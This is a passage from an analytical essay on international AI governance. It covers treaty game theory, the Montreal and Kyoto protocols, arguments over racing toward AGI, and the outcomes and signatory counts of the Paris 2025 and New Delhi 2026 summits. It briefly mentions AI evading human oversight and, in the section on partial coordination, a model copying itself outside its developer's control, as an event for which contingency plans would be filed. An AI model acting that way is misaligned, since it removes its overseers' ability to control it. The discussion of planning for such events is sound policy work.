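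The example ignores that states also care about their position relative to each other. A's offer to pay C 4.5 makes sense when C is a poorer country that wants technology. If C is a military rival, A would be financing a state it fears, and might decline a deal that left both better off.

Domestic politics can also make agreements hard to keep. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments and also with legislators, industries and voters at home, and they can keep only the promises that both sides accept. A leader who truthfully says that parliament will reject a burdensome limit may win concessions abroad. But the talks fail if no deal is acceptable at home in every country. Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government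 means to keep its word but cannot get the agreement through at home, so penalizing its leader will not solve the problem.

In the three-state example, B's cost of 5 is an average over people whose costs differ widely. An AI company facing a three-month delay knows what the delay will cost it, while most of the people the safeguard protects do not know that it protects them. Opponents of a costly limit will therefore usually organise better than its supporters. An election can also change the government's estimate of the cost, even if the technology has not changed.

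### Breadth against depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of states that join it, and its depth is how much it makes them do that they would not have done anyway. Scholars of international law had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, often without much enforcement, and some inferred that enforcement was unimportant. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this inference is wrong, because states often comply with treaties that they wrote to require little of them. An undemanding AI safeguard would have a perfect compliance record, but that record would not show whether the same states would accept a safeguard ten times as burdensome.

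The more an agreement requires of countries, the more they can gain by cheating, so the stronger its enforcement needs to be. Without that enforcement, negotiators can weaken the text until a reluctant country will join, or keep it strong and proceed without that country. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is an example of the first approach, with broad support but weak commitments.

No court or police force can make a state keep a treaty against its will, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying to leaving, given how the others would respond. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such treaties achieve little beyond what states would do anyway when many countries share a resource. This is because the other members can deter a country from leaving only by threatening to reduce their own efforts,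 and when those efforts are very valuable, carrying out the threat would hurt the members making it.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. It may be fewer than three for one problem and 200 or more for another, but worldwide cooperation holds only when the total gains from it are small. Such results favour small groups where a few countries cause most of the problem. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members, as a success.

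Few countries have companies that build frontier models, which is an advantage by this reasoning. But it also means that losing the United States, as happened in Paris, matters far more than losing 20 small states would.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties illustrate these ideas. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Ten years later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Nearly every country now belongs to each treaty, but the two have had very different effects.

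| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 198 | 192 |
| Who had binding limits | All parties, with a delay for developing countries | 37 industrialised countries and the European Community in the original text |
| Trade measures | Bans on trade in CFCs with non-members | None |
| Payments | A fund covering developing countries' extra costs | Credits for projects in countries that had no limits |
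| Main absences | None | The United States never ratified; Canada withdrew |

The United States was close to State A's position on CFCs. Its Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of controls at about $21 billion and expected benefits of more than a trillion dollars even if the country acted alone. Other governments had weaker reasons to act, so the treaty used trade restrictions to give them a stronger one. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members and later restricted other trade with them. A country outside the treaty lost more customers and suppliers as membership grew. This turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, since joining became the better choice once enough others had joined.

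The Montreal Protocol used payments to bring in countries in C's position. In 1990 its members agreed to a three-year fund of $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also became stricter as more countries joined. The original text required members to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase CFCs out.

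The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no effective way to pay countries to accept emissions limits or to penalize them for missing their targets. Rich countries could pay for projects in developing ones, but the recipients did not have to accept limits in return. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but could avoid this by refusing a target for that period. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011, while Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the treaty but took no targets for the second period.

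The American case fits Putnam's account well. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol even though it didn't meet the Senate's conditions, but never submitted it for ratification. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

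Kyoto's compliance record was nevertheless excellent. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first period met their targets, though nine did so only by acquiring credits or allowances from abroad. Several targets were easy to meet because emissions in the former Soviet bloc had fallen with its economies after 1990. Downs and colleagues had warned about this pattern. Global emissions kept rising throughout the period.

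Trade measures and payments were only part of why the Montreal Protocol succeeded. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls because it expected to sell the substitutes. Eliminating CFCs was also much cheaper than changing how the world produces energy. Frontier AI also has few producers, but limiting it could affect as much of the economy as limiting carbon. Restricting access to advanced chips could serve as a trade measure, but the United States, which has the most control over that access, is also the government that most firmly rejects common rules for its own developers.

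### Should rivals race or cooperate?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out four assumptions behind the case for racing and disputes two of them. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. If all four hold, a country that slows down alone lets its rival control AGI first and gain the ability to dominate others. This is a stronger form of the White House's argument for keeping the US lead.

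Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the benefits of winning the race are less certain than they appear. A lead of one model generation may not bring military dominance, rivals can steal models or copy their outputs, and racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner. In their first table of payoffs, a country that races alone gets 4, mutual restraint gives each country 3, and a mutual race gives each 2. Their arguments lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, so racing is still better than restraint if the rival races, and just as good if the rival holds back.

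Their case therefore also depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. They think restraint has this effect because racing persuades the rival that it must race too. In 2025 they also denied that a race was under way, although the White House had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the military argument for racing to build superintelligence also shows why the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would let one state overpower every other, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. The leading state could try to conceal its progress, but projects that large are hard to hide, and a rival that can spy on the project can also keep up, which removes the lead. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as an assurance game, in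 which each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff for a state that thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to cooperate, so inspection could be quite unreliable and still be useful. This threshold depends on the assumed payoffs, and if mutual cooperation were worth only 3, it would rise to 50%. Inspectors may also learn military secrets while checking compliance, which is a common reason for arms-control talks to fail. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence projects, which need very large data centres, but not for AI in general.

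*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the chance of disaster needed to make mutual restraint stable depends on how bad disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough, and if the two are equal, the chance must reach 50%. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning far more than this, for example because advanced AI could greatly extend the leader's own life. The author doubted that government leaders think in those terms.

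*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, a greater catastrophe does not deter a winner-takes-all race, and states deploy AI even when they expect to be worse off for it. In the models that allow cooperation, mutual restraint can prevent catastrophe. But if a state expects its rival to deploy regardless, its own restraint does not make it safer, so the size of the disaster no longer affects its choice. The paper proposes sharing the prize, which would also help in the model by Roussel and colleagues. However, a promise to share is hard to enforce against a winner that can dominate everyone else.

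In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but warned that badly coordinated slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). The company has also argued, in its paper on AI leadership in 2028, that limited computing power is what holds Chinese laboratories back. These positions are compatible if a lead is meant to give time for safety work, but a Chinese official could reasonably take the argument about computing power as a reason to distrust the support for a pause option.

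In July, senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) found striking because the companies compete so fiercely. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI if that became necessary. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported more than 1,100 signatories and listed objections, including that the companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors, that they were naive about China, and that they could simply stop. A passage from the statement quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* answers the last objection by describing the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. That is a fair answer, but it does not explain how to persuade a government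 that would rather race.

Cooperation makes sense for governments that both consider AI very dangerous and can observe each other's activities. It is not clear that the United States and China meet either condition, so a treaty limiting AI development would be premature unless it included verification. This does not justify racing, because the risks of theft, attack and loss of control exist whatever the rival intends.

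### Starting with partial coordination

Countries need not begin with agreements between rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a phased plan that leaves these until last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would instead start with a coalition led by the United States and China that limits the scale of AI training. Their plan addresses the main danger directly, but it needs the two least willing partners from the start. A phased plan can begin sooner, but it leaves out one side of the AI race until the final phase.

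Countries can take some useful steps without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do if certain things went wrong, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. A government that thinks such events are unlikely can still file a plan. Each participant would then know more about how the others will behave, and in an assurance game that knowledge makes cooperation possible. Companies may resist even this, because a published plan makes it harder to change course.

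An agreement that starts with few members may fail to attract others or keep the ones it has. The Montreal Protocol's first members went on to accept deeper cuts and attracted everyone else, while several of the Kyoto Protocol's members dropped their targets after one period. Montreal's founders had used trade and money to give outsiders a reason to join and members a reason to stay. If a small AI coalition only restrained its own members, outsiders would have a chance to catch up, as Anthropic warned. Sharing test results or incident warnings only among members would give outsiders a reason to join.

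## The Paris summit of February 2025

The third summit in the series was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, about ten times as many as at Bletchley. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted the meeting to focus on what AI could do for people and economies, as did the new American administration. Even so, the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the final statement, while China did.

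### A new name and a wider agenda

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. According to CSIS, "action" mostly meant adoption. Leaders in Seoul were already using the new name in May 2024, and the Paris summit's working groups began to meet that summer, months before Donald Trump won the American election. The wider agenda was therefore France's own choice and not a concession to Trump.

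Part of the reason was commercial. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* advertised France's 1,000 or more AI start-ups and its plentiful low-carbon electricity for data centres. In it, Macron wrote that the future of AI was a question of "sovereignty and strategic independence". The hosts also thought that earlier international work had left out too many countries. By their count, seven countries took part in all the major AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. India sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance.

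The group on public-interest AI worked on datasets, open models and other shared tools that countries could use without depending on a few companies. Others dealt with the future of work, with innovation and culture (including copyright), and with coordinating the many existing international initiatives. Safety came under the fifth theme, "Trust in AI". Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* describes this theme as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul discussions, but no longer the main focus of the event.

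The trust group divided its time between safety, disinformation, ethics and discrimination, but the organisers did promise work on serious risks from malicious use. More than 20 states, some 50 civil-society organisations and about 30 companies joined the discussions. The organisers argued that the Bletchley summit had started to build a scientific consensus, so the next step was to develop open technical tools and common standards. They also scheduled a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would work through cyber crises involving AI.

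Specialists had plenty of opportunity to discuss safety in Paris, but the leaders said much less about it. CSIS found that some of the roughly 100 side events focused on frontier AI and loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had led the first International AI Safety Report, went from one to the next.

### What the governments agreed to

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a short text that lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. It differs from the Bletchley Declaration and the two Seoul texts mainly in what it leaves out.

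| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest dangers | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Help with chemical or biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Risks to information integrity |
| AI developers | A particularly strong responsibility for safety | The same responsibility, reaffirmed | No duty, only a note of earlier voluntary commitments |
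| Testing | Better metrics, tools and public expertise | Shared test data and common guidelines through safety institutes | Nothing |
| Next step on severe risks | A research network and national policies | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | Nothing |
| Inclusion and environment | Inclusive AI, development goals | Gender diversity, environmentally sustainable technology | Gender equality, sustainability as a main priority |
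| Next meeting | 2024 | The Paris summit | Several other events, but no further summit in the series |

The word "safety" occurs four times in the statement, so CSIS's impression that the concept of AI safety had disappeared goes slightly too far. But two of those uses refer to the earlier summits, and a third is in a long list with consumer protection and linguistic diversity. The signatories used the word "risks" only once, about information integrity, and did not mention frontier AI, weapons, loss of control or the AI safety institutes.

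In the fourth use, the signatories wrote that harnessing the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". This is the argument that safety helps adoption. A government that relied only on this argument would have little reason to include the rarest and worst dangers in the text.

The Paris text gave more space to the new subjects, but it made few firm promises on them or on safety. Governments noted that they had discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. CSIS found comparatively few concrete actions, and no substantial commitments on the environment.

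The drafters had almost finished the statement before the leaders arrived. The EU's member states unanimously endorsed it on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Apart from filling in the number of countries, the drafters made only one substantive change to a draft dated the next day, which appears in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In that draft, governments reported that they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the final text they only took note of discussions in international bodies.

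That mapping had been the job of the governance working group, where 29 states, along with companies and other organisations, met for seven months. Its two co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the work in a separate text under their own names, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Perhaps some government would not endorse even a survey of who does what. The weakening happened in the final days and affected the content on international governance, not the content on safety, which was already thin.

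### The risk thresholds that never came

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had set out to develop proposals for risk thresholds that governments could consider before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals for them and no new deadline, and the signatories did not explain why. Officials may well have exchanged ideas in private.

The American refusal to sign does not explain why the Paris statement left out the thresholds. Of the 27 countries that had joined the Seoul ministerial statement, 21 signed the Paris one, including France, Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea. The EU states among them accepted the text five days before the United States publicly declined to sign. Some of the 21 may have asked for a sentence renewing the Seoul promise, but the statement did not include one.

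The Seoul wording had made this outcome easy, because the ministers there named no government or institute to write the first draft of the thresholds. France, the next host, had a different idea of what the summit was for. Setting the thresholds was also hard in itself, because any that depended on more than a model's capabilities required governments to agree about a great deal of evidence.

Companies did more to keep their side of the Seoul agreements. CSIS found that many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks had complied by February 2025, but that none presented its framework at the summit. They presented new products instead. The organisers had said the summit would be an opportunity to take stock of these promises, but in the final statement the governments only noted them.

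### Investment and public-interest AI

The financial announcements were much more specific. France said it had secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over the following years. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for the EU, made up of €150 billion pledged by more than 60 European companies and investors, and €50 billion from a Commission programme called InvestAI. These figures are for planned spending, and adding the French and EU totals could count the same project twice.

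Nine founding members (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to support shared data, open models and training. The statement included no budget for it. The organisers also selected about 50 projects from around the world that used AI for the UN's development goals.

Leaders had much more to announce about money than about safety, probably in part because an investment pledge doesn't need a rival government's agreement. A company can promise to build a data centre in France regardless of what the US and Chinese governments think of the summit.

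### Vance, Macron and the Chinese signature

US vice-president JD Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February, moments after the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had appealed for "collective, global efforts" on governance and standards. Vance said he would speak about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four American priorities: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that its growth benefits workers. Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

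Vance aimed most of his criticism at European law. He complained that the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, pushed American companies towards censorship, and that Europe's privacy rules imposed heavy costs on small firms. Without naming China, he also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

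The speech left some room for safety and for international arrangements. Vance allowed that not all safety concerns should "go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Vance also said that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that helped the technology to grow. These remarks make it harder to read the American refusal simply as hostility to any common rule.

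Vance left before von der Leyen and Macron spoke. Both agreed with much of what the Americans had said and favoured less red tape, but they insisted that some rules were needed for people to trust AI.

China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who said that China wanted to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. The summit statement suited Beijing well, though China's signature surprised some observers. It required nothing new of Chinese developers, and its signatories promised to help developing countries build AI, which China had been calling for since 2023. They also listed the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, among their next milestones. China Daily (2025) emphasized access and digital divides in its report on the statement.

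China had endorsed the general principles at Bletchley but not the more specific texts on testing and thresholds, so its support for the Paris statement is weak evidence that it would accept anything more demanding.

### How many signed

All but one of the reports put the number of signatories between 57 and 61, and the other gives a higher figure. The list that the French presidency released on 11 February has 58 numbered lines for countries but includes Estonia twice, so it names 57. It then lists international bodies, campaign groups, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The Canadian government's version, which CNW (2025) distributed the next day, lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries. The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total on the Prime Minister of Canada's list to 60.

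Business Standard (2025) also lists 58 countries and two unions, the EU and the African Union. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives the total as 60 "countries", which is right only if the two unions count as countries. Law Gazette seems to have counted the unions twice, since it lists 60 national governments plus the two unions.

The most useful count of the statement's signatories is 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS and Dawn both give 61 signatories. They may have used a list that included Cambodia but still had Estonia twice, which would give exactly 61, though this is a guess. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, perhaps because others signed later or because it counted more organisations.

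Fifty-eight countries signed in Paris, up from 28 listed at Bletchley, but much of the increase came from the EU. All 27 EU members signed individually in Paris, while only six were named at Bletchley, where the EU represented the rest. Outside the EU, the number of countries rose from 22 to 31.

More earlier signatories were also missing from the Paris statement than most reports suggested. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had signed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but none of them signed in Paris. They may have refused, or they may not have sent anyone with authority to sign. The press focused on the United States and Britain because of their companies, their testing bodies and their part in starting the summit series.

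### Why the United States stayed out

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the statement. Most reporters looked for one in Vance's speech, which suggested that the United States objected to regulation. PYMNTS reported that a source close to the organisers had expected the refusal for that reason. But dislike of regulation explains the speech better than it explains the refusal. The statement did not contain the word "regulation", create any legal duty or endorse the European laws that Vance had attacked. A year later, in New Delhi, the same administration endorsed another voluntary declaration.

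The language on inclusion and the environment is a more likely obstacle, and CSIS reported that the Americans had objected to it. The United States had agreed in Seoul to promote "gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable technology, but in February 2025 a new president was removing diversity and climate policy from the federal government. The title of the Paris statement began with "Inclusive and Sustainable", so American officials could not have treated those ideas as minor. Jeni Tennison, director of the campaign group Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that she was not surprised the administration had declined a text on such themes.

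An official from a signatory country who was present at the talks said that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report. The summit statement made coordination in international governance a priority and repeated a commitment to start two UN bodies on AI, a dialogue among governments and a scientific panel. The official is anonymous and did not represent the US, but the explanation fits the administration's later complaints about the UN and its rejection, in New Delhi, of global governance.

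Objections to multilateral governance and to the language on inclusion and sustainability therefore best explain the refusal to sign, though the two are hard to separate. Either objection would have been enough for an administration that saw little benefit in signing.

### Why Britain stayed out

A British government spokesperson explained the country's decision on the day, and a minister gave almost the same explanation in July. Replying to a question from the House of Lords, Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security.

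Britain's complaint about security accurately describes the text, which has nothing on cyberattacks or weapons and includes a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI. Ministers were plainly thinking about security, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. Yet Britain had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which did not mention national security either. The difference may be that Seoul also produced a ministerial statement that dealt directly with weapons, while no such statement accompanied the leaders' statement in Paris.

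Other accounts from the British side are harder to reconcile with the official one. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", and PYMNTS reported that a government source had concerns about language that Britain could not amend. The text could have been too vague on security and too restrictive on something else, but ministers never identified the restrictive part. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

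Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington when it refused to sign the summit declaration. Downing Street denied this, saying the decision was about the national interest. The suspicion was still reasonable, because Britain wanted good trade terms and Trump had just announced tariffs on imported steel and aluminium. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with the Americans.

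Britain also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The sustainability agreement suggests that Britain was not simply copying the Americans. But few people outside the conference noticed those agreements, while a British signature on the leaders' statement would have left the United States conspicuously alone among the Western powers. Britain already had some complaints about the text, and the American position probably made refusing to sign more attractive. The public record doesn't show whether Britain would have signed if the Americans had.

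### Why an agenda of opportunity did not win over Washington

Governments disagreed about more than safety and innovation, since France and the United States had similar priorities on those issues and still had difficulty agreeing. Macron celebrated investment and offered nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". CSIS concluded that Vance clearly agreed with Macron about putting opportunity ahead of rights and risks.

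Vance and the French organisers disagreed about who should benefit from AI. Vance told the leaders that the most powerful AI would be built in the United States with American chips. The French organisers complained of "excessive concentration" of the market in a few private hands, and many of the largest AI companies are American. Public-interest AI was meant to give other countries an alternative, and the signatories included avoiding market concentration in their priority on innovation. If the United States had signed, it would have endorsed a plan to make other countries less dependent on American companies.

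France had also changed the subject of the summit, but it kept the earlier summits' assumption that governments should work towards a common approach to AI. The Paris text tied that approach more closely to the UN. A government that puts innovation first may object to any common approach, whether it is about weapons or jobs.

Weakening a text brings in a reluctant country only if negotiators weaken the parts that country objects to. The Paris text dropped the safety content but kept the language on inclusion, sustainability and the UN. It was shallower than the Bletchley text, and the United States, home to the leading developers, still did not sign. The weaker text also gave Britain a respectable reason to refuse.

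A narrower text on cyberattacks and biological weapons, with no new role for the UN, might have done better. Britain wanted more on security, and in July the White House proposed government testing of frontier models for both dangers. China might then have stayed out, as it did from the testing statement at Bletchley. Quite possibly, no substantive text would have satisfied all three governments in February 2025. But the hosts, who got neither an ambitious safety agreement without the Americans nor an agreeable statement about opportunity with them, had other options besides those two.

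### How people judged the summit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. According to CSIS, many civil-society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed, because frontier models had become much more capable since then and the leaders had chosen to talk about going faster.

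Others thought that the earlier summits had concentrated on the wrong things. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* also describes the event as a missed opportunity, but it favours shifting the main focus of regulation from AI safety to competition policy and stronger protection for workers. On this view, a summit on jobs, energy and market power addressed harms that people already faced. A worker managed by an algorithm may reasonably care more about these harms than about a model that might one day evade human control.

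Defenders of the wider agenda could also point to the number of governments attending, since far fewer had taken part in the leaders' session at Seoul. Those who wanted less regulation also had reason to be pleased. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's cautious approach, though it was praising Vance more than anything the hosts had achieved.

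The criticism on safety is stronger. Governments had made a specific promise with a deadline, and they let the deadline pass without comment. The defence based on present harms is weakened by how little the signatories promised to do about them. On jobs they recognised a need for more knowledge, and on energy they welcomed an observatory. Wider participation was a gain, but it did not require dropping the thresholds, since the 27 countries that had promised a report on them could have presented it to a summit of 100. France itself returned to the subject in November 2026 with a declaration on AI safety and security that far fewer countries joined.

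As the Paris meeting closed, Macron's office announced that India would host the next one. Some European officials, however, told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

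## How rotating hosts changed the summits

The summit series that India took over has never had a treaty, a permanent secretariat or a fixed agenda, so each host chooses the name, decides whom to invite, sets up the working groups and circulates the draft declaration. The host also decides whether promises from earlier summits come up again.

Countries become hosts by volunteering. At the Paris summit, Swiss minister Albert Rösti expressed interest in hosting. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's cabinet, said that hosting would strengthen Switzerland's position as a centre of research and innovation and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. By January 2026 it had secured funding and made preparations with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The final decision was due in New Delhi, where the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin,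 announced in February that Geneva would host in 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

A government that volunteers to host a summit and pays for it will naturally want something for itself. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. They saw advantages in this, since a host has a strong incentive to make its summit succeed and its negotiators can use the publicity to get commitments from others. But work that doesn't interest the next host can lapse, as the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds did in Paris.

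### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in a developing country. Britain had kept its summit small, but India admitted some 300,000 people, according to Brookings. The organisers held more than 550 preparatory events, 80 of them abroad, according to a summit report filed with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The summit had seven themes, and its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), attaches at least one voluntary initiative to each.

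| Theme | Voluntary initiatives |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A "commons" for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | A second commons, for technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
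| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

Governments "take note of" most of these initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges them without adopting them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and none of the initiatives has a budget, a named manager or a deadline.

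Safety falls under the declaration's third theme. The signatories wrote that secure, trustworthy and robust AI is "foundational to building trust", and that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text, which also does not mention weapons, frontier models or loss of control. A report from the news agency AFP in Free Malaysia Today (2026) describes the declaration as cautious about dangers from misinformation to new pathogens, but the signatories named none of those dangers.

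The New Delhi summit's documents did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. Risk thresholds were missing for a second time, and so were some of France's projects. Energy and jobs were on the agenda, but the declaration left out the observatories on them that governments had favoured in Paris. A change of host can evidently cause any unfinished work to be dropped, whether or not it concerns safety.

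Another developing country, however, would probably have chosen a similar agenda, because many of them share India's fear of being excluded from the technology. It might still have asked whether the earlier promises had been kept.

### Counting the endorsements

India had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but delayed it by a day. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that it had more than 70 signatories, that he hoped to pass 80, and that "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The drafting history supports his explanation. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text except for small corrections and the list of names, so governments had more or less settled the wording before the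 summit opened.

By Saturday 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, a total of 88 (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The Indian foreign ministry's list has since grown to 92, with 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

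All the increase since Paris came from outside the EU, where the number of signatory countries rose from 31 to 63. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration, compared with three at Bletchley. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it. Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the United States endorsed it after not signing in Paris.

Countries could endorse the text without taking much part in the summit. China was "all but absent" from the meeting, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). China still endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests that no country had to concede much.

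### Why the United States endorsed this text

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On the Friday, he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The next day, the United States joined other countries in endorsing the declaration.

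Brookings suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new governing bodies. The wording agreed in New Delhi supports this, because governments promised to respect national sovereignty and left out the two UN bodies on AI that they had supported in Paris. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls this omission "particularly striking", since the UN's first dialogue on AI governance was only months away.

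The New Delhi text also dropped the language on diversity and climate. It contains nothing on gender and treats energy as a matter of efficiency. Kratsios attacked these subjects, complaining of "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and of a "general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN dialogue. His remarks are good evidence that the language on multilateral governance, inclusion and sustainability, more than any mention of safety, had kept the United States from signing in Paris. The United States signed in New Delhi after India's drafters removed that language.

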